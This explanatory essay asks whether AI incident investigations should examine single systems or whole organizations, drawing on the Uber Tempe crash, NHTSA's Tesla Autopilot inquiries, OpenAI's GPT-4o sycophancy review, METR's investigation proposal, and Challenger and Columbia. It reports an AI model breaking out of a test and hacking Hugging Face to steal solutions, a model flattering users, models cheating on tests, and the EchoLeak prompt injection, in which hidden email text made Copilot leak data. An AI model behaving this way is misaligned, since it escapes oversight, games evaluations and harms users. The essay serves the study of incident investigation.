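# Should AI incident investigations target single systems or organizational patterns?

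## What the scope of an investigation decides

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into why an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and how to stop it from happening again. Investigators have to settle its scope early, because it determines which records they request, whom they interview and what remedies they can recommend. Investigating one chatbot release will usually lead only to a fix for that release, while investigating the company behind it may change how the company tests everything it ships.

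Here, an AI incident means an event in which an AI system causes harm or contributes to it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts both harm and near harm as incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the field's other definitions, including those in recent laws, differ in the same way.

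Whether near misses count as incidents affects the scope of an investigation. If they do, an investigator looking into one harmful event may also have records of earlier harmless ones to compare it with. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that aviation rules require no-blame investigation of near misses. AI has no widely adopted system even for collecting them, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

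Developers are the best-equipped investigators because they hold the activity logs, the full documentation and the model. They investigate mainly to learn enough to fix the product. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran inquiries into their own models in 2026. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that companies' methods are mostly unpublished and follow no common standard, and that companies have little incentive to share some of what they find. Developers can also invite outside evaluators, who can learn only what their access permits. Regulators investigate to enforce the law. They can demand information that outsiders never see, though they may lack the expertise to interpret it. Courts usually become involved last, to decide who should pay.

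The purpose of an investigation affects what people will disclose. Companies that fear lawsuits tend to hide forensic findings, which could become evidence of negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, reports signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. Transport safety boards avoid part of this problem. They are public bodies that investigate accidents to prevent new ones, and they do not assign legal liability. The best-known American one is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Because its mandate is transport, it investigates AI only when the AI is part of a transport accident.

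### Breadth and causal depth

Arguments about scope often confuse breadth with causal depth. Breadth is the number of systems and events an investigation covers. Causal depth is how far back it traces causes, from the immediate fault to management decisions. A single-system investigation covers one model, release or product, wherever customers use it. An organizational investigation covers a company's practices across several products, events or years. These two terms specify an investigation's breadth but not its causal depth.

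| | Stops near the immediate fault | Traces causes back to management |
|---|---|---|
| One system or event | The public account of EchoLeak, a security hole in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Ezell and colleagues analysed | The NTSB's investigation of the 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe, Arizona |
| Several systems or events | The NTSB's 2018 study of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes, which examined headlights, bumpers, automatic braking and road design | The outside review that Uber's self-driving unit commissioned after Tempe, which covered the unit's procedures and organization as a whole |

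The public account of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, is narrow and shallow. Copilot is an office assistant that runs on a language model and can read a user's email. Security testers found that an email with hidden instructions could make it disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened, which may be enough for a patch, but they don't explain how and why the assistant complied or how the product shipped with the weakness.

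The Tempe case is good evidence that a narrow inquiry can go deep enough to examine a company's management without becoming an investigation of the whole company.

### One crash, traced to safety culture

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

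The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. It also could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left it recognised an emergency, but Uber's engineers had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. After that second it still did not brake hard, because the design ruled out emergency braking that could soften a crash but not prevent it. Meanwhile, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

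An investigator could have ended with a list of software faults and a distracted driver. The board's formal "probable cause" is the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. But the board also named contributing causes at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of countering "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture.

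The investigation found that the unit had no safety division, no corporate safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did that job. About five months before the crash, the unit had gone from two people in each car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The unit had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them.

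The board reached these conclusions by investigating a single crash. It listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and none of the board's 19 findings concerns them. The board could investigate in depth because it had interviews, company records and Uber's participation as a formal party to the investigation. It also looked beyond the company, at Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the federal road-safety regulator's reliance on voluntary safety reports.

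Uber fixed the software, and its own simulation indicated that a version from September 2018 would have braked in time. It also restored the second operator, installed cameras that alert supervisors when a driver looks away, and created a separate safety department. The NTSB judged that the organizational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, and its one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risk. When the board reported, Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, so its record since the crash provided little evidence of whether the deeper investigation had improved safety.

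A second reason for caution is that, with a single event and no comparison group, it is hard to tell which of a company's failings mattered and which were merely present. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, reanalyzed the Tempe crash using the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures, which people commit at the moment of the accident, and latent failures, which earlier decisions leave in the system. He warns of hindsight bias and notes that some researchers object to a focus on higher-level causes at the expense of front-line error. The Tempe report gives them an example. The board cited Uber's patchy drug testing as a sign of poor safety culture while accepting that operator impairment played no part in the crash.

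### Where management fits among the causes of an AI failure

The Tempe accident involved a car, and its investigators could draw on decades of practice in tracing accidents to organizations. Ezell and colleagues set out to build a comparable approach for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or an email account. They sort the causes of incidents into three groups.

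System factors are design and development choices that stay the same wherever customers use the agent. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods that shaped the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

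Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague request, a tool with more permissions than the task needs, or a web page that hides malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes an agent makes when it observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply a human-like mind. These errors result from system and contextual factors and are closest to the harm in the chain of causes. In EchoLeak, the attacker planted hidden text in an inbox the assistant could read (contextual), the scaffolding failed to filter it (system), and the model either mistook it for a legitimate request or recognised that it wasn't one and complied anyway (cognitive).

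Management decisions have no obvious place in this scheme. System factors are the closest fit, since somebody at the company made or approved every one of those choices, but the detailed list that Ezell and colleagues give under that heading covers things like poisoned data, feedback that rewards the wrong goal and an underspecified system prompt. It has no entry for a rushed deadline, an understaffed review or a manager who overruled a warning. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which they cite as a model, has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. The last two have no clear counterpart in the AI version. Uber's rule about holding back the brakes would fit easily as a system factor, but its decision to remove the second operator and its failure to watch its camera footage would not.

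Ezell and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, so others can fill this gap. It still matters in practice, because the causes on a checklist determine the evidence that companies keep. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation, logs of changes to each model version and details of tools. Those records would show an investigator what changed in a model, but not necessarily who approved the change or who objected to it. Sidhu and colleagues also ask for registers of the risks a company assumed and records of its oversight structures and its routes for approval and escalation. Investigators need these additional records to examine management's role in an incident.

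*Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses the same three groups of causes and adds a separate analysis of organizational decisions, which "matters as much as the technical analysis". Most of its questions, though, are about whether the business deploying an agent used it for a purpose the design did not cover or ignored warnings from testing. It still gives little attention to the managers of the company that trained the model.

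### What counts as one system

An investigation of a single system also has to identify that system, and with AI it is often unclear where one system ends and another begins. The Tempe investigators had one damaged car, its recorded data and a named software platform. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of those weights saved at different stages. The developer may release one checkpoint, replace it with a later one under the same product name, and then train a successor on much of the same data.

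The version of a system that failed may be gone before anyone examines it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) work through a hypothetical case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and the provider updates the model before the regulator looks at it. They propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact version and configuration that produced it. Without one, an outside investigator has to assume that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm.

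In the same imaginary case, the provider traces the fault to poisoned data from fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a model to a purpose. If the provider had also used that data for other models, the data itself would need fixing, and every model trained on it might have the same fault. Technical fingerprinting can help establish whether one model derives from another, which might help investigators decide which related models to include. But the developer usually keeps the training data and its history, which are often the best evidence of where a fault began.

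The boundary also blurs across products, because thousands of them can use the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent, and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application that relies on it. It also gives two reasons for less alarm: each provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a rival's model in reserve. Having a reserve model does more to protect customers from an outage than to help an investigator. But if the model families also differ in the failures that matter, that would be a real argument for treating models separately.

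Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or two, and how many incidents to count when one model does a little harm in each of many deployments. European rules for computer failures at financial firms partly address this by grouping related incidents that share a root cause, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites as a tested mechanism. But somebody must find the root cause before incidents can be grouped this way. An investigator therefore cannot always decide how many systems to include before looking for the cause, because the number may depend on what the cause is.

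A shared cause is a single practice or condition that produces failures in more than one product. A recurrence is a later failure with the same or a closely related cause, in the same product or another. Once investigators trace a shared cause from one model into its successor, their inquiry is partly organizational, even if nobody decided that it should be.

### Three positions

People disagree about which starting point for an investigation is most likely to prevent the next failure at an AI developer. Some would investigate the system, staying with the model or product that failed and tracing its causes as far back as the evidence allows. Others would investigate the organization, because they think the practices behind one failure are probably producing others. A third group would start narrow and widen the investigation when failures recur, so that only developers with a record of repeated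 trouble face a company-wide inquiry.

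## The case for investigating one system at a time

The main argument for investigating only the system that failed is that it yields better evidence. An investigator with access to a model can repeat the same task, changing one condition at a time to see when the failure stops, but can't rerun a company with a different safety culture. After the Tempe crash, Uber could check in simulation whether new software would have braked in time, but the NTSB's finding about Uber's culture, however well supported, was a judgement that could not be tested this way.

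Investigating one system also has practical advantages. Every copy of a model is identical, so a fix that works on one should work on all. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everybody at once, though it cannot change copies that users have downloaded. A company that receives specific questions about one release knows what it has to answer, and will struggle to reply with general statements about its commitment to safety. A small inquiry should also finish sooner than a large one.

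Another argument is that investigators need to explain individual incidents before they can establish a pattern. A model that does something alarming may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, or it may have misread an instruction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", notes that when researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. An investigator who adds up ten incidents without explaining any of them could accuse a company of a pattern when the incidents were unrelated mistakes.

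American car regulators have long pursued one defect at a time, so their record is a good test of these claims. Between 1966 and 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and its predecessor managed recalls of more than 766 million vehicles.

### How a vehicle defect investigation works

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the procedure of the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, which has a staff of more than 90 and begins by screening incoming information. The public sends in more than 6,000 complaints a month, and manufacturers must file regular reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and property damage. Staff discard anything unrelated to vehicle safety, such as complaints about upholstery, and score the rest on a grid of severity against frequency. On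 the general version of the grid, a hidden fault that could kill someone reaches the top risk category at the second-lowest of five frequency levels, while a fault that causes only minor injuries does not reach it at any frequency.

Staff work out the frequency by counting incidents together only if they appear to share a fault, meaning that the same or a similar part failed in a similar way under similar conditions. Even a narrow investigation therefore begins by comparing incidents. It stays narrow because staff group the incidents by part rather than by company.

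If the risk looks high enough, the office opens a preliminary evaluation. It publishes a short document that names the vehicles and the suspected defect, and it sends the manufacturer a letter asking for technical records and details of related complaints and crashes. Some cases end at this stage, as when NHTSA evaluated complaints that Teslas were braking suddenly at speed with nothing ahead of them. It closed the case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but added that this did not rule out a defect.

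Cases that need more work move to an engineering analysis, in which investigators can test vehicles, run surveys and ask rival manufacturers whether similar products fail in the same way. If the evidence points to a defect, the manufacturer usually agrees to a recall before NHTSA makes a formal finding. If the manufacturer refuses, a panel of experts may review the case, and the agency can request a recall and ultimately order one. Often the agency doesn't need to investigate formally. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls but counted only 88 formal investigations, because many manufacturers acted after informal discussions.

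A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. It must then notify owners within 60 days of that report, offer a free remedy, and tell NHTSA each quarter, for at least six quarters, how many vehicles it has fixed. If there are signs that the recall missed some vehicles or that the remedy does not work, NHTSA can investigate the recall itself by opening a recall query.

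NHTSA has a poor record of finishing investigations on time. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2023), in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets. Those targets were 120 days for preliminary evaluations and recall queries, and a year for engineering analyses. NHTSA has since given itself more time, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

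| Type of investigation | Average time open, 2018–2019 sample | NHTSA's current target |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 617 days | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | 1,001 days | 18 months |
| Recall query | 488 days | 8 months |

Eleven of the 27 cases were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages will have been longer. In a smaller sample from 2021, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 296 days, but seven of the eight investigations still missed their targets. Staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and extensions for manufacturers. None of these has much to do with how broad the investigations were. A narrow scope does not make an investigation quick, though a company-wide inquiry by the same office would presumably have taken even longer.

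### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA has applied this procedure to Tesla's Autopilot, which controls the car's speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead, and steers it within its lane. The driver has to supervise the system at all times.

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation because Teslas with Autopilot on had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that by June 2022 investigators had identified 16 such crashes, some involving road-maintenance trucks, and were looking at about 830,000 vehicles. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven cars that had recorded more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of these cars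 gave no attention alerts until the last minute before the collision. The drivers had been satisfying Tesla's attention check while failing to react to a parked fire engine or police car.

NHTSA took the view that drivers' misuse of the system does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. That August, NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla another request for information, which defined terms like "Level 2" driver assistance so that both sides would use them the same way.

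The agency closed the analysis in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to brake for.
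- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

All 13 of the fatal crashes in these groups, which killed 14 people, were frontal collisions.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators tested the cause of the crashes. Investigators could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where they examined drivers' actions, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. They also tested the cars and compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. When a driver turned the wheel slightly, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, while the other systems paused and resumed automatically.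 Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. The agency concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that encouraged them to rely on it.

The Autopilot investigators had hundreds of crashes involving the same product, while the Tempe investigators had only one crash, and they could also compare that product with competitors that handled the same problem differently. This is an advantage of organizing an inquiry around one system, and an AI developer's logs could give investigators far more cases than NHTSA had.

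In December 2023, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 vehicles with Autopilot. It issued a software update to improve the warnings to drivers and make it clearer which features were on. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the vehicles, almost 99 percent, had received the update by January 2026.

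The update may not have made drivers more attentive. NHTSA opened a recall query on the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same kinds after the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left other updates that seemed to address the same problem out of the recall. In tests with the camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

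The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion, and fatal crashes continue. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reported that a 2024 Model Y left an interstate highway in Missouri and that Tesla's filing listed its driver assistance as on. A single crash can't show that the remedy failed, and stronger evidence is hard to get because nobody has a reliable crash rate from before and after the recall. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

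The investigation took 28 months to produce a recall. It established a cause convincingly and led to a fix that reached nearly every car, but it is unclear how much the fix helped.

A later Tesla case went more smoothly. NHTSA was investigating low-speed collisions involving Summon, a feature that drives an empty or nearly empty car through a parking lot to its owner. The faults were specific. Snow had blocked the cameras in at least two crashes, and one car had failed to stop for a garage gate. Tesla released six software updates during the investigation, as Electrek reported, without waiting for a recall order. NHTSA judged the updates adequate and closed the case, according to MOVEMNT's *NHTSA drops investigation into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon*. A camera that cannot detect snow on its lens is much easier to fix than a design like Autopilot's that lets people stop paying attention.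 Many failures of language models, including flattery, look more like the Autopilot problem.

### How OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI took only about a week to publish a detailed explanation of what had gone wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. An update had made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. This was a serious fault in a product that, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users.

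OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. In the final part of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the thumbs data probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

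OpenAI was right to call this an early assessment. Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, which is good evidence that the update caused it but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI could have tested the role of the thumbs signal by retraining the model without it, but it did not report doing so.

Several layers of testing had failed to stop the release. The results of OpenAI's automated tests were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' concerns outweighed the good results, and it chose to launch. No test in the release process measured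 sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The review, published on May 2, covered much more than the reward signal. OpenAI admitted that it had handled behavioural problems less rigorously than other safety risks. It promised to let such problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testers and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the review to a good postmortem,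 the report that engineers write after a service goes down.

OpenAI's review of a single release is a strong example in favor of narrow investigations, because the company quickly found a flaw in how it approved every release. This was partly because OpenAI was investigating itself, so it had all the records and didn't have to request information and wait for a reply. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what happened. OpenAI didn't state in the review who decided to launch or whether they were under pressure to meet a deadline, and outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps its promise to give testers' concerns more weight.

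### METR's proposal for outside investigators

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents or at least review them in depth. It published its proposal on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Updates* presents the proposal as a way to investigate a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

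The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions, one of which is about the behaviour itself. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, and trace how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of the model colluded, and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances.

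METR's remaining questions are about the cause: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. NHTSA asks something similar to the last question in a recall query, but only after the manufacturer has issued its fix. METR would have investigators ask it before then, which might have been useful with Autopilot.

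Answering these questions requires much more access than outside researchers normally get. They would have to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the environments in which the incident happened, interviews with staff, and permission to run automated classifiers over the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred there. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to study how it influenced the model. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacks this kind of experiment, which is likely to be expensive because it requires retraining the model.

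METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower first one could give the public basic facts sooner. In its own inquiry at OpenAI, METR agreed on seven questions with the company on July 29 and published its report on August 26, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Four weeks is extremely fast by NHTSA's standards.

The proposal starts from a single incident but could extend beyond it. METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and reserve deep investigations for the worst, much as NHTSA screens complaints before opening a case. If investigators found the source of a problem in the training data, they would also want to know which other models were trained on the same data.

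### Fixes that expire and failures that look isolated

Replacing a model can erase the benefit of fixing it. The Autopilot recall covered model years as far back as 2012, so an update in 2023 could still protect someone in an old car. Language models don't stay in service that long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of launching it, and an investigation as long as the one into Autopilot would have outlasted them all.

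How long a fix lasts depends on where investigators find the cause. A change to the system prompt may be lost when the developer replaces the model it was written for, but a sycophancy test can protect every later release if the company keeps running it and acts on the results. If investigators identify a bad reward signal, the developer can leave it out of the next model too. The risk that a fix will expire is therefore a strong reason to investigate a failure in depth, but a weaker reason to widen the investigation.

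The complaint that a narrow frame lets a company present each failure as isolated is harder to answer. The Autopilot investigation began with a cluster of collisions with emergency vehicles and grew to cover a defect in every Tesla that had the system, because investigators kept finding the same weakness. But it covered only Autopilot. The 489 crashes that NHTSA set aside included 75 with a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, and one of those was fatal. MOVEMNT reports that the agency has been investigating Full Self-Driving separately, after nine crashes. Separating the two inquiries made the findings about Autopilot cleaner, but it also meant that the Autopilot inquiry did not have to settle whether Tesla took too lax an approach to drivers' attention in both products. NHTSA's closing documents do not examine how Tesla's managers arrived at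 that approach.

Defenders of narrow investigations can reply that regulators can examine a company's conduct separately. NHTSA can open a timeliness query to examine whether a manufacturer reported a defect promptly, or an audit query to look into how it handles its reporting duties and recalls. One audit query, into Mercedes-Benz's handling of recalls, ended after a $20 million civil penalty. But NHTSA has to decide to open such a case, and it rarely does. The Inspector General's audit counted seven audit queries since 2018 and one timeliness query.

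## The case for investigating the organization

Supporters of organizational investigations argue that a company's practices outlast its products. Two models it releases a year apart may have different weights and faults, but often the same managers set their deadlines, the same teams tested them and the same process approved them for launch. Any weakness in that process can still affect the next model after the first is repaired. For example, OpenAI's launch tests for the flattering version of GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so they could have missed the same fault in any other model.

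Supporters of investigating the organization also argue that the best time to find a dangerous practice is before it hurts anyone, and that people investigating one failed product have little reason to look for practices that have not yet caused a failure. This argument is older than modern AI and comes mostly from research on nuclear plants, hospitals and spacecraft, especially the work of the psychologist James Reason, the engineer Nancy Leveson and the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

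### Latent conditions

Reason started with much smaller mistakes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that he began collecting everyday errors after he spooned cat food into his teapot while a hungry cat howled at him. In the 1980s, a decade of disasters that included Chernobyl, he turned to why large, well-protected systems fail. In 1987, he and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched an answer on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent layers of protection, and Reason put holes in them.

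The best-known version of this idea is the Swiss cheese model in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). A hazardous operation has several layers of defence, such as alarms, trained staff and written procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, but the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole rarely does harm because the next layer stops the danger. An accident happens when holes in many layers briefly line up.

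Some holes are active failures, or mistakes made on the spot, and their effects are usually brief. Others come from latent conditions (Reason's later name for latent failures). Designers, procedure writers and senior managers create these conditions, sometimes years before an accident, through decisions that may have been reasonable. A latent condition can make mistakes more likely, as understaffing and time pressure do, or it can leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

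Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which will keep coming until somebody drains the swamp. He also thought latent conditions were easier to find than active failures were to predict, so he wanted organizations to search for them before anything went wrong.

When different people keep making the same mistake, the conditions they share are a more likely cause than individual carelessness. For example, doctors are supposed to inject the cancer drug vincristine into a vein, but some have injected it into the spine, which is usually fatal. A British government report counted 14 such accidents in the UK after 1985. In a later case, a hospital pharmacy sent a patient's two drugs to the ward in the same bag, a label partly covered the warning on the vincristine syringe, and the syringe fitted the spinal needle. Some of these conditions existed in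 many hospitals, so even a thorough investigation of one hospital's management would have been too narrow to deal with them all.

Reason also pointed to aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control centres that did dangerous work with few accidents. Their staff treated a failure as a possible sign of a wider problem and looked for ways to reform the whole system. This habit may have prevented accidents, but researchers chose these organizations because they were already safe, so the studies can't show that it did.

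### Safety as a problem of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson, a professor at MIT, draws on control engineering to describe an organization as a hierarchy in which each level sets limits on the one below. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain engineers, and operators or software constrain the machine. Each level also needs feedback from below to know whether its limits are working. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, often because somebody is acting on an outdated understanding of the situation. They may give an unsafe instruction, fail to give a necessary one, or give the right one too late.

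In Leveson's view, this can happen even if every component works as intended. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the jolt of its legs unfolding produced a false landing signal, which led the software to shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, but the engineers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

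OpenAI similarly attributed GPT-4o's flattery to several changes acting together. An investigator following Leveson would ask what feedback managers had when they approved the launch, and which other launches the company had approved while missing the same information.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physical cause was a leak in a joint of one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but the morning was cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. Hot gas escaped past the rings and burned its way to the shuttle's main fuel tank.

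That June, a presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, called the decision to launch flawed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead at an air temperature of 36 degrees, and the officials who gave final approval did not know about the dispute.

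The commission told NASA to redesign the joint under independent supervision, but most of its nine recommendations went further. It wanted a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA, a stronger shuttle program manager, better communication from Marshall and a flight rate that matched the agency's resources. It also traced the problem through years of earlier flights, in a chapter titled "An Accident Rooted in History". The first inquiry therefore examined the organization as well as the faulty part.

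Vaughan examined the same history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to a common view that they had knowingly broken them and gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, the danger had grown because of how managers and engineers interpreted evidence. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring, which the designers had not expected. Engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint still had enough margin to be safe, and the shuttle flew again. After each safe return, they accepted that amount of damage as normal and judged the next, slightly worse case against it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

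This process can make the last decision before an accident look reasonable, because that decision differs so little from the previous one. The same could happen at an AI developer. Staff might see a model cheat on a test, decide that the cheating is harmless, release the model, and then treat that amount of cheating as the baseline for the next model. An investigator who examined only the latest release might find it hardly worse than its predecessor. To see the trend, the investigator would need the records of several releases.

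### Columbia

NASA completed 87 more shuttle missions before it lost another crew. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than two pounds broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed it from the inside, and all seven astronauts died.

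The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tested whether foam could have broken the shuttle's wing. Engineers fired a piece of foam at a real wing panel at about the speed of the original impact, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across. But in its August 2003 report, the board said NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

One reason was that, after enough safe landings, managers had come to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem. NASA's design rules did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the missions for which the board had pictures. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have wanted proof that it was safe. NASA was also pushing to finish a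 stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and its safety staff got their funding from the program they were supposed to check.

The board recognized the pattern from Challenger, and Vaughan helped it compare the two accidents. A different part had failed 17 years later, under largely different managers, but in both cases NASA had grown used to a known fault and had failed to act on its engineers' concerns. This repetition is the best evidence from the two accidents for an organizational cause. The Rogers commission had only one accident to study, so it was less able to show that the problem would continue after the booster joint was fixed.

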